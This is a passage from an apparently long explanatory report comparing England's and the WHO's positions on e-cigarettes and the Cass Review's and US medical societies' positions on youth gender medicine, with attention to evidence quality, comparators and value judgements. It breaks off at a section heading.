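The WHO has never endorsed a figure like England's. In its 2019 report on the tobacco epidemic, quoted in Tobacco Reporter's *WHO in no doubt* (2019), it wrote that nobody had conclusively estimated the level of risk but that e-cigarettes were "undoubtedly harmful". In January 2020 it added that there was not enough evidence to support using them to quit smoking. British researchers responded angrily, according to MedicalBrief. Hajek called the WHO's document "particularly malign", and John Britton, a respiratory physician at Nottingham, said it misrepresented the evidence.

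The WHO's fullest policy statement is *Electronic cigarettes* (2023), a call to action published that December. It argued that selling e-cigarettes as consumer products had not been proven to have a net benefit for public health. The WHO called on countries with bans to enforce them, and on other countries to ban all flavours, cap nicotine and prohibit attractive packaging. It said governments should use e-cigarettes to help smokers quit only after exhausting other proven methods, and should then regulate them as medicines. An accompanying statement, *Urgent action needed to protect children and prevent the uptake of e-cigarettes* (2023), warned that vapour also poses risks to bystanders.

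In its position on harm reduction, WHO (2025) accused tobacco companies of using the language of public health to sell addictive products. It estimated that more than 15 million children aged 13 to 15 now vape, and advised people who use nicotine products to quit with proven methods instead of consumer products. Its regional office for the Western Pacific made a similar case in *Electronic cigarettes (E-cigarettes)* (2026).

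Britain still takes the opposite approach for smokers. Roberts (2026) reports in *Nicotine vapes best chance to quit smoking, major review finds* that local National Health Service (NHS) stop-smoking services offer vapes or other help, while the NHS tells children and non-smokers never to vape.

| Question | England's reviews | WHO | Conflict? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How harmful is vaping compared with smoking? | Around or at least 95% less (2015); a small fraction of the risks (2018, 2022) | No figure; the true risk will become clearer over time (2025) | Yes, about certainty |
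| Should non-smokers start? | No | No | No |
| Does vapour endanger bystanders? | No risk (2015); long, heavy exposure raises levels of nicotine or toxic substances (2022) | It poses risks (2023) | Yes in 2015, less by 2022 |
| Do vapes help smokers quit? | Yes | Not proven at population level for consumer products (2023) | Partly |
| Does vaping lead young people to smoke? | No evidence so far (2015) | It raises uptake nearly threefold (2024) | Yes |
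| What should governments do? | Let adults buy regulated vapes and encourage smokers to switch | Enforce bans or regulate strictly; use vapes for quitting only as medicines | Yes |

### How much the comparator explains

Cancer Council Victoria's *Population-level benefits and harms of increasing e-cigarette use* (2019) lists three comparisons that matter for the health effects of vaping: vaping against smoking, vaping against using neither product, and vaping on top of smoking. Public Health England's headline uses the first, while the WHO's warnings mostly use the second.

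The 2022 English review made the first two comparisons by measuring traces of toxic substances in people's blood, urine and saliva. Vapers had far lower levels of several of these substances than smokers did. A marker of acrolein, a lung irritant, was 71% lower, and a marker of NNN, a substance in tobacco that causes cancer, was 90% lower. Vapers had higher levels of nitrosamines, the group that includes NNN, than people who used neither product, though some of this may have been left over from earlier smoking. For most of the volatile chemicals with data the review could pool, vapers and non-users did not differ significantly. A writer could accurately cite the review for either "much less toxic than smoking" or "more toxic than nothing".

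Public Health England (PHE) made the same point when it answered its critics in September 2015. In *E-cigarettes* (2015), it reasoned that if vaping carried 5% of the risk of smoking, it would be a big step down for a smoker but "a very sizeable increase in risk for non-smokers". PHE's and the WHO's positions are compatible on how vaping compares with smoking and with doing neither.

The third comparison is often missing from England's headline. In its standing advice, *Tobacco* (2024), the WHO warns that using both cigarettes and e-cigarettes is at least as dangerous as using either alone, and probably more so. PHE's 95% figure was for people who switch completely, so a smoker who starts vaping but smokes as much as before gets none of that reduction in harm.

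Leaving out the comparator can also mislead people. The 2022 review of studies on public messages found that warnings about the harms of vaping, mostly aimed at young people, generally made people more likely to think vaping was at least as harmful as smoking. In 2021, only 34% of adult smokers in England knew that vaping was less harmful than smoking. Messages comparing vaping favourably with smoking corrected that mistake, but the reviewers warned that they could also lead young people to try vaping. An AI system could therefore mislead a smoker with an accurate quotation from the WHO, or a 15-year-old with an accurate quotation from PHE.

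The comparator doesn't explain why one body published a number and the other refused to, and it has little bearing on the disputes over quitting and over young people.

### Where the 95% came from

*Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes the workshop behind the figure. In July 2013 experts in pharmacology, toxicology, medicine, psychiatry, policy and law met in London for two days. The Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which the psychiatrist David Nutt founded, chose the participants. They used *multi-criteria decision analysis* (MCDA), a method for comparing options on measures with no common unit, such as deaths, addiction and money.

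The group agreed on 12 products, from cigarettes to nicotine patches, and 14 kinds of harm. Some harms affected the user, such as illness, dependence and lost income, while others affected other people, such as second-hand smoke, fires and costs to the economy. The group then scored every product on every harm, from 0 for no harm to 100 for the worst product, so a score of 50 meant half as harmful as the worst.

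Next it weighted the harms. For each one, the experts asked how big the gap was between the most and least harmful products, and how much they cared about that gap. This is called *swing weighting*. They gave the most important gap among harms to users a weight of 100 and judged the most important gap among harms to others, economic cost, to matter 70% as much. A computer program rescaled the weights to add up to 100% and calculated:

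overall harm = sum of (weight × score) across all 14 harms

A product's overall harm score depends on how much weight each harm is given. Suppose only two harms are counted, and a hypothetical product scores 2 for deaths and 40 for dependence. If deaths carry 70% of the weight, its overall score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 13.4. If dependence carries 70%, the score is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 40 = 28.6, more than twice as high, even though the product's effects are the same.

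Cigarettes scored 99.6 at the workshop, followed by small cigars at 67. Pipes scored 22, e-cigarettes 4, and nicotine patches and similar treatments about 2. By these scores, e-cigarettes are about 96% less harmful than cigarettes, which is close to PHE's "around 95%".

That total includes harms to others, which the panel scored partly by how many people worldwide used each product. E-cigarettes were fairly new in 2013, so they scored better on these harms than they would have if everybody had switched to them. But Nutt, Phillips and colleagues (2016) explain in *E-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking*, their reply to critics, that PHE used the results for harms to the user. Those harms carried 67% of the weight, and nearly all of the e-cigarette's 4 points came from them. Dividing 4 by 67 gives 6%, which makes e-cigarettes 94% less harmful to the user, so leaving out harms to others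 makes little difference.

The 95% figure is easier to misuse when someone converts it into deaths. In Tobacco Reporter's *Vaping 95 percent less harmful than smoking*, McNeill estimates that if every smoker in England switched to vaping, annual deaths would fall from 80,000 to about 4,000, and perhaps much lower. That is 5% of the current deaths, but the workshop's harm score also includes dependence, lost income and damaged relationships, so a product with 5% of the harm need not cause 5% of the deaths.

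### The Lancet's criticism and the reply

Nine days after PHE published its review, the Lancet attacked the figure in an editorial, *E-cigarettes* (2015), noting that the BBC had reported it as a certainty. O'Dowd (2015), in *Leading journal questions Public Health England's stance on e-cigarettes*, quotes the Lancet's complaint that PHE had relied on an "extraordinarily flimsy foundation". According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Did Public Health England get it right over e-cigarettes?*, public health professors Martin McKee and Simon Capewell argued in the BMJ that the debate about benefits and harms was "far from over".

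Critics could quote the workshop's own paper, in which Nutt and colleagues acknowledged that hard evidence was missing for most of the products on most kinds of harm, and that they had used no formal criterion to recruit the experts. One participant had consulted for an e-cigarette distributor. The journal's editors added a note that another had connections with an e-cigarette company associated with British American Tobacco.

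In 2016, Nutt and colleagues replied that there was abundant evidence on cigarettes, and that the scarcity of reports of serious harm from e-cigarettes, which millions of people had bought since 2006, was itself evidence. They defended the scores as expert judgements, supported by data where there were any. For example, they had scored e-cigarettes as worse than cigarettes for direct poisoning because somebody could swallow the nicotine liquid. They said that a facilitator had made participants justify their scores, and that changing the scores and weights had barely affected the results. They also said their funder had told them that it took no money from tobacco or e-cigarette companies.

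The argument from experience is reasonable for harms that appear quickly. It is much weaker for lung cancer, which usually takes decades to develop, because the workshop met only seven years after e-cigarettes came on the market. Changing the scores and weights also can't reveal an error that all the participants shared.

Public Health England also argued from the chemistry of vapour, which lacked most of the harmful substances in smoke and contained the others mostly at below 5% of their level in smoke. Later measurements support a reduction in exposure more strongly than they support an exact figure. None of the main reductions that the 2022 review reported for vapers reached 95%, and the reduction in one marker of a cancer-causing nitrosamine was 58%. These results don't refute the 95% estimate, because such markers also pick up past smoking, diet and traffic fumes, and a 58% fall in a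 marker doesn't imply an equal fall in disease. The evidence that vaping is far less harmful than smoking is strong, but the 95% figure is still a panel's judgement, and no study has measured it.

The WHO can therefore reasonably decline to give a percentage, but advice that leaves smokers with no idea how the two products compare is harder to defend. In *Public Health Consequences of E-Cigarettes* (2018), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine compared them without giving a percentage. They found conclusive evidence that switching completely to e-cigarettes reduces exposure to many toxic substances, and they judged e-cigarettes likely to be far less harmful than cigarettes. The English reviewers broadly adopted the Academies' levels of evidence for their 2022 report.

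### Do e-cigarettes help people quit?

The National Academies were more cautious than PHE about whether vapes help people quit smoking. They gave most weight to randomised trials, and there were few in 2018. They found moderate evidence that vapes with nicotine worked better than vapes without it, but too little trial evidence to compare vapes with approved treatments. Overall, they found limited evidence that vapes help people quit.

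PHE had been more willing to rely on what smokers did outside trials. In 2015 it pointed out that about 13,000 people had used e-cigarettes with support from English stop-smoking services in the past year, and that 65% had quit. But these people had chosen e-cigarettes themselves and also had expert help, so the figure can't show how much the e-cigarettes contributed.

Researchers have since run many more trials. Cochrane's latest update, announced in *Vapes help more people quit smoking than other methods* on 26 August 2026, covers 80 randomised trials with 29,861 participants. Nicotine vapes led to about 4 more quitters per 100 people than nicotine replacement such as patches and gum, and the reviewers rated this evidence as high certainty. Roberts puts the quit rates at about 6 in 100 with traditional aids and 10 in 100 with vapes, a relative increase of about 60%, so most people failed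 to quit with either method.

Nicotine vapes also led to about 2 more quitters per 100 than vapes without nicotine. They also did better than behavioural support or no support, but this evidence is less certain because of weaknesses in the trials' design. The reviewers found no evidence that vaping to quit increased serious harm, and called for longer studies. Their findings apply only to regulated nicotine vapes.

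The WHO's current position does not directly contradict these results. Its claim is about e-cigarettes "as consumer products", and a later brief, WHO (2024), adds "under real-world conditions". Cochrane asked whether giving a smoker a vape makes that person more likely to quit, while the WHO is asking whether more people will quit in a country that lets shops sell vapes. Vapes could help the smokers who are given them without increasing the number of people who quit nationally, for instance if most people who buy vapes go on smoking as well.

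*World Health Organization's Misguided Call for E-Cigarette Flavor Ban*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, calls this wording a technicality that undermines good trial evidence. The WHO's claim has become narrower. In January 2020 it found too little evidence to support any use of vapes for quitting smoking. In March 2023 it still advised against promoting them "until adequate evidence is available", as quoted in HIFA's *Tobacco (77) Q5. What are the pros and cons of vaping?* (2023). The qualification about consumer products is prominent in its statements from December 2023 on.

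The conflict is real when the WHO advises individuals. In its 2025 position, the WHO advises people to choose proven methods such as nicotine replacement. High-certainty evidence shows that vapes work better than nicotine replacement, and the effect of shop sales on the whole population is irrelevant to a smoker deciding how to quit. The WHO could reply that national regulators have checked patches for safety and that a smoker who switches to vapes may stay addicted to nicotine. Those are fair reasons for a smoker to try patches first, but they don't show that patches work better.

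### Do young people move from vaping to cigarettes?

In a December 2023 statement, the WHO reported that young people who vape are almost three times more likely to smoke later. In its January 2024 advice, it went further and made a causal claim, that vaping *increases* the uptake of cigarettes nearly threefold. Studies support the association, but causation is much harder to establish because teenagers who try vapes may also be the ones who would have tried cigarettes anyway.

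Some researchers have tried to allow for this. MedicalBrief summarises a study in which Keller-Hamilton and colleagues followed 1,220 boys in Ohio for two years and compared each boy who vaped with two similar boys who didn't. The vapers were 2.71 times as likely to start smoking (confidence interval 1.89 to 3.87). This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but the researchers could match the boys only on characteristics they had measured.

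PHE argued from national trends instead. In 2015 it noted that smoking among young people had kept falling as vaping spread, and that fewer than 1% of young people who had never smoked were regular vapers. If vaping were leading many teenagers to cigarettes, one might expect their smoking rate to rise.

But a national trend could easily hide such an effect. Suppose 9% of teenagers vape, and 4 in every 100 of the others take up smoking. If vaping itself tripled the risk, 12 in every 100 vapers would take up smoking, 8 more than otherwise. Across all teenagers, that adds 0.09 × 8 ≈ 0.7 smokers per 100, and higher taxes or a change in fashion could cancel out that increase.

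Later English figures can support either side. In the survey of 11- to 18-year-olds that the 2022 review used, vaping rose from 4.8% in 2020 to 8.6% in 2022, while smoking fell from 6.7% to 6.0%. But between 2021 and 2022 both rose, vaping from 4.0% to 8.6% and smoking from 4.1% to 6.0%. The reviewers warned that the pandemic may have distorted the numbers.

The National Academies found substantial evidence that vaping makes young people more likely to try cigarettes, which puts them closer to the WHO than to PHE on this question. PHE's "no evidence so far" was too reassuring as a general statement, and it is now more than a decade old. The WHO's causal claim is too confident. The bodies disagree here about facts and certainty, so choosing a comparator won't settle the disagreement.

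### Precaution and national policy

The policy dispute depends on all the earlier ones, and rough arithmetic shows which matter most. If a lifetime of smoking does 1 unit of harm and a lifetime of vaping does 0.05, as PHE estimated, a smoker who switches completely avoids 0.95 units and a non-smoker who starts vaping adds 0.05, so 19 new vapers would cancel the benefit from one smoker who switched. If vaping were four times as harmful as PHE thought, at 0.20 units, four new vapers would cancel it.

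A young person who takes up cigarettes because of vaping adds one unit of harm, which cancels the benefit of slightly more than one smoker switching to e-cigarettes. Whether vaping causes smoking could therefore affect the total more than whether it is 95% or 80% less harmful. These calculations also slightly overstate the benefit of e-cigarettes, because a smoker who switches at 50 has already suffered much of the damage that a teenager who starts smoking could still avoid.

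Nobody knows these quantities well enough to complete the calculation, so governments have to decide what to do in the meantime. The WHO wants proof of a net benefit before it will support selling vapes as consumer products. PHE treated continued smoking as the more urgent danger, and feared that exaggerated warnings would deter smokers from switching. Strict rules could leave people smoking who would otherwise have switched, while loose rules could lead to addiction in people who would never have used nicotine.

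Flavours are an example of this choice. The 2022 review found some evidence that sweet flavours help smokers switch, and that fruit flavours were the most popular among both adults and young people. A flavour ban would make vapes less attractive to both groups. The WHO, whose main concern is children, supports a ban, while England's reviewers asked for more research and tighter control of marketing.

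The two bodies also advise different governments. In 2015 England could combine vaping with free stop-smoking services, a coming ban on sales to under-18s and new European limits on advertising. The WHO's advice must also suit the 74 countries that, by its count, have no rules on e-cigarettes, and the 88 with no minimum age for buying them. Advice to let adults buy regulated vapes is of little use in a country without a regulator. This explains some of the disagreement, but the WHO's standard applies to rich countries too. In *The World Health Organization's Call to Action on E-cigarettes* (2023), Smoke-Free Canada interprets the call for medicines-only access as applying to Canada, Britain and New Zealand, which all encourage smokers to quit by vaping. It found that Canada had adopted only one of eight product rules that the WHO recommended, a limit on nicotine.

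British policy on children has moved towards the WHO's, and Roberts points to plans for less enticing names and flavours. The two still differ on smokers. In 2015 PHE looked forward to vapes that doctors could prescribe as licensed medicines, the only form in which the WHO would accept them as a way to quit. Seven years later, the English reviewers reported that Britain still had none.

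## The Cass Review and US medical societies on youth gender medicine

*Gender dysphoria* is distress at a mismatch between a person's gender identity and the sex registered at their birth. Doctors can treat it in adolescents with drugs that stop puberty and with hormones that change the body. In 2024 the Cass Review, an independent inquiry for England's NHS, found the evidence too weak to support either treatment as routine care for under-18s. Several US medical societies support offering both to adolescents who meet certain criteria. Cass's reviewers found no randomised trials of these treatments in adolescents, whereas researchers have tested mammograms and vapes in large randomised trials.

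Most puberty blockers are drugs called gonadotropin-releasing hormone analogues, which stop the body making the sex hormones that drive puberty. According to the systematic review *Use of gonadotropin-releasing hormone agonists in transgender and gender diverse youth*, doctors prescribe them to give a young person time to explore their identity, to prevent permanent changes that may cause distress, and to make a later move to hormones easier. Cross-sex hormones, also called gender-affirming hormones, are testosterone for people registered female at birth and oestrogen for people registered male. Some of their effects, such as a deeper voice or breast growth, are permanent.

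### What Cass's reviewers found

NHS England commissioned the inquiry from Hilary Cass, a paediatrician, in 2020. Referrals to the UK's gender service for young people rose from 210 in 2011–12 to 3,585 in 2021–22, according to Taylor, Hall and colleagues (2024) in *Clinical guidelines for children and adolescents experiencing gender dysphoria or incongruence*. The patients also changed. The Cass Review's *Final Report* (2024) explains that clinicians had developed their approach for birth-registered males who came in childhood. Many newer patients were birth-registered females who came in adolescence, often with other difficulties.

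A team at the University of York carried out seven systematic reviews for Cass, two of them on medical treatment. *Interventions to suppress puberty in adolescents experiencing gender dysphoria or incongruence* (Taylor, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) covers puberty blockers. *Masculinising and feminising hormone interventions for adolescents experiencing gender dysphoria or incongruence* (Taylor, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) covers hormones. Both searches ran to April 2022.

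The reviewers scored each study on a modified Newcastle–Ottawa Scale, a checklist for studies without randomisation. Studies earned points for how well the participants represented patients in general, how comparable the groups were, and how well the researchers measured outcomes and followed people up. A cohort study, which compares groups over time, could earn up to 9 points, and other designs, such as before-and-after studies, could earn up to 8. Studies with half the points or fewer counted as low quality, those with up to 75% as moderate, and the rest as high. The reviewers left the results of low-quality studies out of their synthesis of the findings.

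| | Puberty blockers | Hormones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studies found | 50 | 53 |
| High, moderate and low quality | 1, 25 and 24 | 1, 33 and 19 |
| Intended physical effect | Consistent evidence that they suppress puberty | Consistent evidence of masculine or feminine changes, to varying degrees |
| Gender dysphoria | No change in two studies | Reduced in one study |
| Mental health | Improvement in some studies, no change in others | Mostly improved after about a year |
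| Bone density | Fell during treatment in several studies | Rose in two studies, unchanged in two |
| Fertility | No conclusion | No conclusion |

More than half of the studies of each treatment measured the same patients before and after treatment, with no comparison group. If teenagers feel better after a year on hormones, the hormones may have helped, but so may counselling or growing older. Families also tend to seek help when things are at their worst, so some improvement is likely even without hormones.

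The lack of a comparison group also makes it hard to interpret a finding of no change. The two studies that measured gender dysphoria before and after puberty blockers followed 44 patients in the UK and 70 in the Netherlands, and found no change. Sceptics can argue that the drugs didn't relieve the distress they were meant to treat. Supporters can argue that one of the original aims was to stop dysphoria getting worse as puberty advanced, so no change may be a success. To tell which reading is right, researchers would need to know what happened to similar adolescents who went through puberty without the drugs.

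Only one study tried to compare blockers with psychological support alone. Both groups functioned better after six months of support. One group then started blockers and kept improving, and by 18 months it was doing considerably better than the group still waiting. This is some evidence of benefit, but the sample was small, and the clinic had not considered the waiting adolescents immediately eligible for blockers, so they may have had more difficulties to begin with.

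The evidence on hormones is somewhat more favourable. Taylor and colleagues concluded that moderate-quality studies suggest mental health may improve during treatment. Results on suicidal thoughts and behaviour were less consistent. Two before-and-after studies found a reduction. Two other studies compared treated and untreated adolescents at a single point in time, and only one found a difference.

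Cass concluded that a medical pathway would not be the best option for most young people with gender-related distress, but accepted that transition would be the best outcome for some. She backed a research trial of puberty blockers. NHS England's *Children and young people's gender services* records her view that hormones could remain available from 16, but with "extreme caution" and a clear reason for not waiting until 18. In March 2024 the NHS stopped offering puberty blockers as routine treatment for gender dysphoria. In May the government banned new prescriptions for under-18s as an emergency measure, and the next government said it would make the ban permanent.

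### How many studies they left out

Campaigners widely repeated the claim that Cass had discarded 98% of the evidence. Full Fact's *It's misleading to say 100 studies were not included* (2024) traces the figure to the 101 of 103 studies that the York team had not rated as high quality, because some people assumed that only the two high-quality studies had counted. Labour MP Dawn Butler, relying on a briefing from the charity Stonewall, told Parliament that around 100 studies were missing. She later corrected the record.

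Cass's reviewers drew results from just over half of the studies they assessed, so the claim that they discarded most of them is false. The York papers show that they assessed all 103 studies and excluded the 43 low-quality ones from the synthesis. They also left out five moderate-quality studies, mostly because these didn't report the effects of blockers and hormones separately. That left 55, or 53%. Some studies are counted twice in the 103, because many covered both treatments and the two reviews overlap.

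Neither of the two studies that the reviewers rated high was a randomised trial, although some critics also believed that the reviewers had required such trials. The confusion may have come from earlier English reviews by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which used GRADE and so gave randomised trials a higher starting rating.

### Criticism of the York reviews

*Critically appraising the cass report* (Noone, Southgate and colleagues, 2025) makes a more careful case against the York reviews. It applies ROBIS, a tool for judging the risk of bias in systematic reviews, and rates all seven as high risk. The York team registered its methods in advance, then departed from them without explanation. For some reviews it used a different quality scale from the one it had planned, and it excluded qualitative research that the plan had included. Most of the reviews also excluded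 studies not in English.

Noone and colleagues' most important objection is to the quality cut-off. They argue that the synthesis should have included every study and accounted for its weaknesses, unless the reviewers had justified an exclusion rule beforehand. A single score can also hide what is wrong with a study. Losing two points because a clinic treated unusual patients may matter less than losing two because half the patients were lost to follow-up.

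The cut-off could have affected the conclusions about puberty blockers and mental health. Taylor and colleagues report that 8 of the 12 studies with psychological outcomes were low quality, and say this may explain why an earlier review found some evidence of benefit while theirs found no consistent evidence. They also acknowledge that they may have excluded some studies that deserved a moderate rating because they were poorly reported. Catherine Hewitt, one of the York reviewers, defended the approach on the radio programme *More or Less*, saying that you can get an answer from low-quality evidence but can't be sure whether to believe it.

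A different method would probably not have made the evidence look strong. Noone and colleagues would have preferred ROBINS-I, which judges a study against an ideal randomised trial, and a before-and-after study is unlikely to do well by that standard. Researchers at McMaster University in Canada graded the evidence again and were at least as cautious. Miroshnychenko, Roldan and colleagues (2025) found seven before-and-after studies of puberty blockers, covering gender dysphoria, depression, general functioning and bone density, and rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. For hormones in people under 26, the McMaster team wrote that they could not rule out either benefit or harm, as quoted in BMJ Group's *Syntheses of available evidence suggest it's impossible to determine pros or cons* (2025).

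The York and McMaster ratings measure different things, though a reader or AI system comparing only their wording may think they contradict each other. York's "moderate quality" describes how well researchers carried out a single study of its kind, while McMaster's "very low certainty" describes how far anybody can trust the combined estimate. Several moderate-quality before-and-after studies can easily produce a combined estimate with very low certainty, since none of them shows what would have happened without treatment.

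The McMaster reviews received funding from the Society for Evidence-based Gender Medicine (SEGM), a group that campaigns for more caution about these treatments. That is a reason to check the reviews carefully, but Swedish reviewers and NICE had also found the evidence inconclusive.

### More favourable readings

Other reviewers have drawn more encouraging conclusions from the research. A 2024 report for Utah's legislature by the University of Utah's College of Pharmacy judged the treatments beneficial for mental health. *Rapid Review of Gender-Affirming Healthcare for Children and Adolescents*, a South African review of literature from 2021 to 2025, found that average mental health was broadly stable or improved and that serious side effects were rare, though it also said the studies had methodological limitations. The South African reviewers gave more weight to the direction of most results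 than the McMaster team, which focused more on how easily bias could have produced them.

The German-language guideline is more permissive than the Cass Review. Its final version appeared in March 2025, and SEGM, a critic of the guideline, says it is based on the consensus of clinicians who support these treatments. SEGM reports that the developers had planned a guideline of Germany's highest, evidence-based class but stopped searching the literature systematically after 2019 because they lacked the resources. More than half of the studies in each York review appeared between 2020 and 2022, so a search that ended in 2019 would have missed them. Switzerland started its own review before deciding whether to accept the guideline.

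How reviewers frame their questions also greatly affects how much evidence they find. NHS England (2026) reviewed the evidence on oestrogen alone for young people who identify as female and want a physical transition. It screened 1,233 references, read 69 papers in full and included four. The *Open letter to NHS Director for Specialised Services*, which opposes NHS restrictions on hormones for young people, says this was one of ten such narrow reviews. Together they found 11 eligible studies, and six of the reviews found none. The York team had found 53 studies of hormones. According to the letter, the narrow questions excluded the largest prospective study funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

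Reviewers have a good reason to ask narrow questions. Most of the York studies of hormones included adolescents who had also taken puberty blockers, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of hormones. But excluding those studies also excludes most of what is known about how the treatment works in practice. The counts of four and 53 studies are both accurate, and they differ because the reviewers asked different questions.

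### What the US guidelines rest on

The US societies used different evidence and methods to produce their documents, though these are often cited together to show a medical consensus. Block, in *Gender dysphoria in young people is rising—and so is professional disagreement* (2023), examined the basis for each document.

The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, published its current guideline in 2017. It commissioned two systematic reviews, one on how sex hormones affect cholesterol and heart disease and one on how they affect bones. Neither assessed whether treatment relieves gender dysphoria, which Gordon Guyatt, a co-developer of GRADE, called arguably "the most important outcome". Using GRADE, the Society rated the quality of evidence for all its recommendations on adolescents as low or very low.

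The American Academy of Pediatrics did not carry out a systematic review for its 2018 policy statement, which recommends access to puberty blockers, hormones and, case by case, surgery. Jason Rafferty, the statement's lead author, told Block that the process was very comprehensive but "doesn't quite fit the definition of systematic review". Rafferty also said the statement was never meant to be a treatment protocol or guideline. In August 2023 the Academy reaffirmed the policy and said it would commission a systematic review, as Block (2023) reports in *US paediatric leaders back gender affirming approach while also ordering evidence review*. Guyatt objected to reaffirming the policy before the review, since trustworthy guidelines follow a systematic review.

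The World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), an international body that began in the United States, has strongly influenced American practice. For its 2022 standards, it commissioned systematic reviews from Johns Hopkins University. One found low-strength evidence that hormones may improve quality of life, depression and anxiety among transgender people, and called for more research, especially in adolescents. WPATH said a systematic review of outcomes in adolescents was not possible because there were too few studies. Guyatt replied that a systematic review is always possible, even if it finds nothing.

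| Document | Systematic reviews behind it | Advice for under-18s | York score for rigour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endocrine Society, 2017 | Hormones and heart health; hormones and bones | Blockers and hormones for those who meet criteria | 42% |
| American Academy of Pediatrics, 2018 | None at the time | Access to blockers and hormones; surgery case by case | 12% |
| WPATH, 2022 | Several, but none of outcomes in adolescents | Treatment after a full assessment, with no minimum age for hormones | 35% |
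| Finland, 2020 | Its own review | Psychological support first; medical treatment at two research clinics | 51% |
| Sweden, 2022 | Its own reviews | Medical treatment only in research or exceptional cases | 71% |
| Cass Review, 2024 | The York reviews | Research on blockers; hormones from 16 with extreme caution | Not scored |

The bodies did not all grade the same evidence. The York team reviewed effects on dysphoria and mental health, while the Endocrine Society commissioned reviews of physical side effects and the Academy commissioned none until later. If an AI system reported that "US societies reviewed the evidence and reached the opposite conclusion to Cass", it would be wrong to say that they reviewed the evidence.

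The guidelines are also not independent of one another. Taylor and colleagues identified 23 sets of clinical guidance worldwide and found that earlier Endocrine Society and WPATH documents had influenced nearly all the national and regional ones. WPATH co-sponsored the Endocrine Society's guideline and commented on drafts. WPATH's 2022 standards cite several guidelines that had drawn on the previous edition. If most guidelines endorsing a treatment draw on the same two sources, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

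The last column of the table comes from the same review, which used the AGREE II checklist to appraise the 19 guidelines that described their methods. All three appraisers recommended only the Swedish and Finnish guidelines for use. Noone and colleagues object that those were the most restrictive guidelines, and that other teams using the same checklist gave higher marks to guidelines more supportive of treatment. The marks also vary by domain. The Endocrine Society's guideline scored 92% for editorial independence, Sweden's 36% and Finland's zero. Finland's reviewers judged all their studies poor because of their design, and did not grade them individually. The Swedish and Finnish guidelines do explain more clearly how the evidence led to the advice, but this doesn't make the advice correct.

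### Agreement on certainty, disagreement on action

Most of the bodies that graded the research on adolescents agree that it is weak. The Endocrine Society rated its certainty as low or very low, the McMaster team mostly agreed, and Sweden's reviewers found the evidence insufficient and inconclusive. The York team found no high-quality study of puberty blockers with a suitable design.

The health bodies disagree mainly about what to do. Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare decided that for minors, the risks of treatment currently outweigh the possible benefits. The Endocrine Society placed a high value on avoiding "an unsatisfactory physical outcome" once the changes of puberty had become irreversible, and "a lower value on avoiding potential harm". Both are value judgments, and both bodies deserve credit for making them openly. Someone could accept the Society's ratings of how certain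 the evidence is and still prefer Sweden's advice.

The bodies also disagree somewhat about how certain the evidence is, mostly in WPATH's case. WPATH claimed "strong evidence" that gender-affirming treatments, including hormones and surgery, improve quality of life. Mark Helfand, a specialist in evidence reviews at Oregon Health and Science University, told Block that several such statements conflicted with the findings of WPATH's own reviewers. WPATH was writing about transgender people in general, so the evidence on adolescents may be even weaker.

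### When GRADE allows a strong recommendation

GRADE discourages strong recommendations when certainty is low, but the *GRADE Handbook* lists five situations that may justify one:

- The condition threatens the patient's life, and low-certainty evidence suggests that treatment helps. The panel can strongly recommend it.
- The benefit is uncertain, but the harm or a very high cost is well established. The panel can strongly recommend against it.
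- Two treatments appear equally good on low-certainty evidence, and one is clearly less harmful. The panel can strongly recommend the safer one.
- Two treatments are clearly equally good, and low-certainty evidence suggests that one is more harmful. The panel can strongly recommend against that one.
- The treatment has a well-established but modest benefit, and low-certainty evidence suggests a possible catastrophic harm. The panel can strongly recommend against it.

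The Endocrine Society used weaker wording, "we suggest", for starting puberty suppression at the first physical signs of puberty, and stronger wording, "we recommend", for using gonadotropin-releasing hormone analogues. Guyatt criticised the Society for pairing strong recommendations with weak evidence. When Block asked about this, the Society cited GRADE's five exceptions but did not say which one applied. But the stronger wording may concern only the choice of drug once a doctor has decided to suppress puberty, which is a much narrower claim than saying nearly every eligible adolescent should have the treatment.

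The exception for threats to life is the most obvious one for supporters to use, because young people with gender dysphoria have high rates of suicidal thoughts and self-harm. But they would also need evidence that treatment reduces deaths. The Johns Hopkins reviewers could not draw conclusions about the effect of hormones on death by suicide, and the York team's results on suicidal thoughts and behaviour were mixed.

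Opponents of treatment would have just as much trouble justifying a strong recommendation against it, because the second exception requires well-established harm. The best-supported harm of puberty blockers in the York review is lower bone density, but that evidence also comes mainly from before-and-after studies, and some patients' bone density recovered on hormones. Uncertainty about fertility is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence of harm.

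When evidence is this uncertain, panels using GRADE ordinarily make a conditional recommendation for or against a treatment. They can also recommend limiting the treatment to research, but the GRADE handbook reserves this for cases where the evidence is too weak to support the treatment, further research could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and that research is worth its cost. A legal ban goes further than any of these recommendations because it removes the choice even from patients whose doctors think they would benefit.

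### The case for restricting treatment to research

Adolescents who take these treatments are usually physically healthy, and some of the changes are permanent. Supporters of restriction argue that doctors should first show that the benefits are large enough to justify those changes. The York reviewers found only one study of puberty blockers that measured fertility, and they couldn't use it because it didn't separate blockers from hormones. A 14-year-old may also find it hard to judge how much having children will matter to them at 35.

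Earlier results may not apply to today's patients either. The original Dutch protocol selected adolescents aged 12 or older whose dysphoria had begun in childhood and intensified during puberty, and who had any serious psychological problems under control. Later guidelines relaxed some of these criteria, while clinics saw many more patients whose dysphoria had first appeared in adolescence. Block cites two studies suggesting that as many as 20% to 30% of patients may stop taking hormones within a few years. People can stop for reasons other than regret, such as cost, side effects or satisfaction with the changes so far, but the figures make it harder to assume that every patient's wishes will stay the same.

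Puberty blockers may also be less of a pause than doctors intended. Recent studies suggest that nearly all adolescents who take them go on to hormones. This could mean that clinics select the right patients, or that stopping puberty makes dysphoria less likely to fade. A study without a comparison group can't distinguish these explanations, which have opposite implications for treatment.

Routine treatment can prevent the research needed to justify it. If adolescents can get a drug from any clinic, few will agree to a trial that might make them wait. The US National Institutes of Health began funding a large study of these treatments in 2015, after their use had spread, and the study had no untreated comparison group. Robert Garofalo, one of the study's leaders, said in 2022 that the evidence base was still being assembled and lagged behind clinical practice.

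### The case for offering treatment case by case

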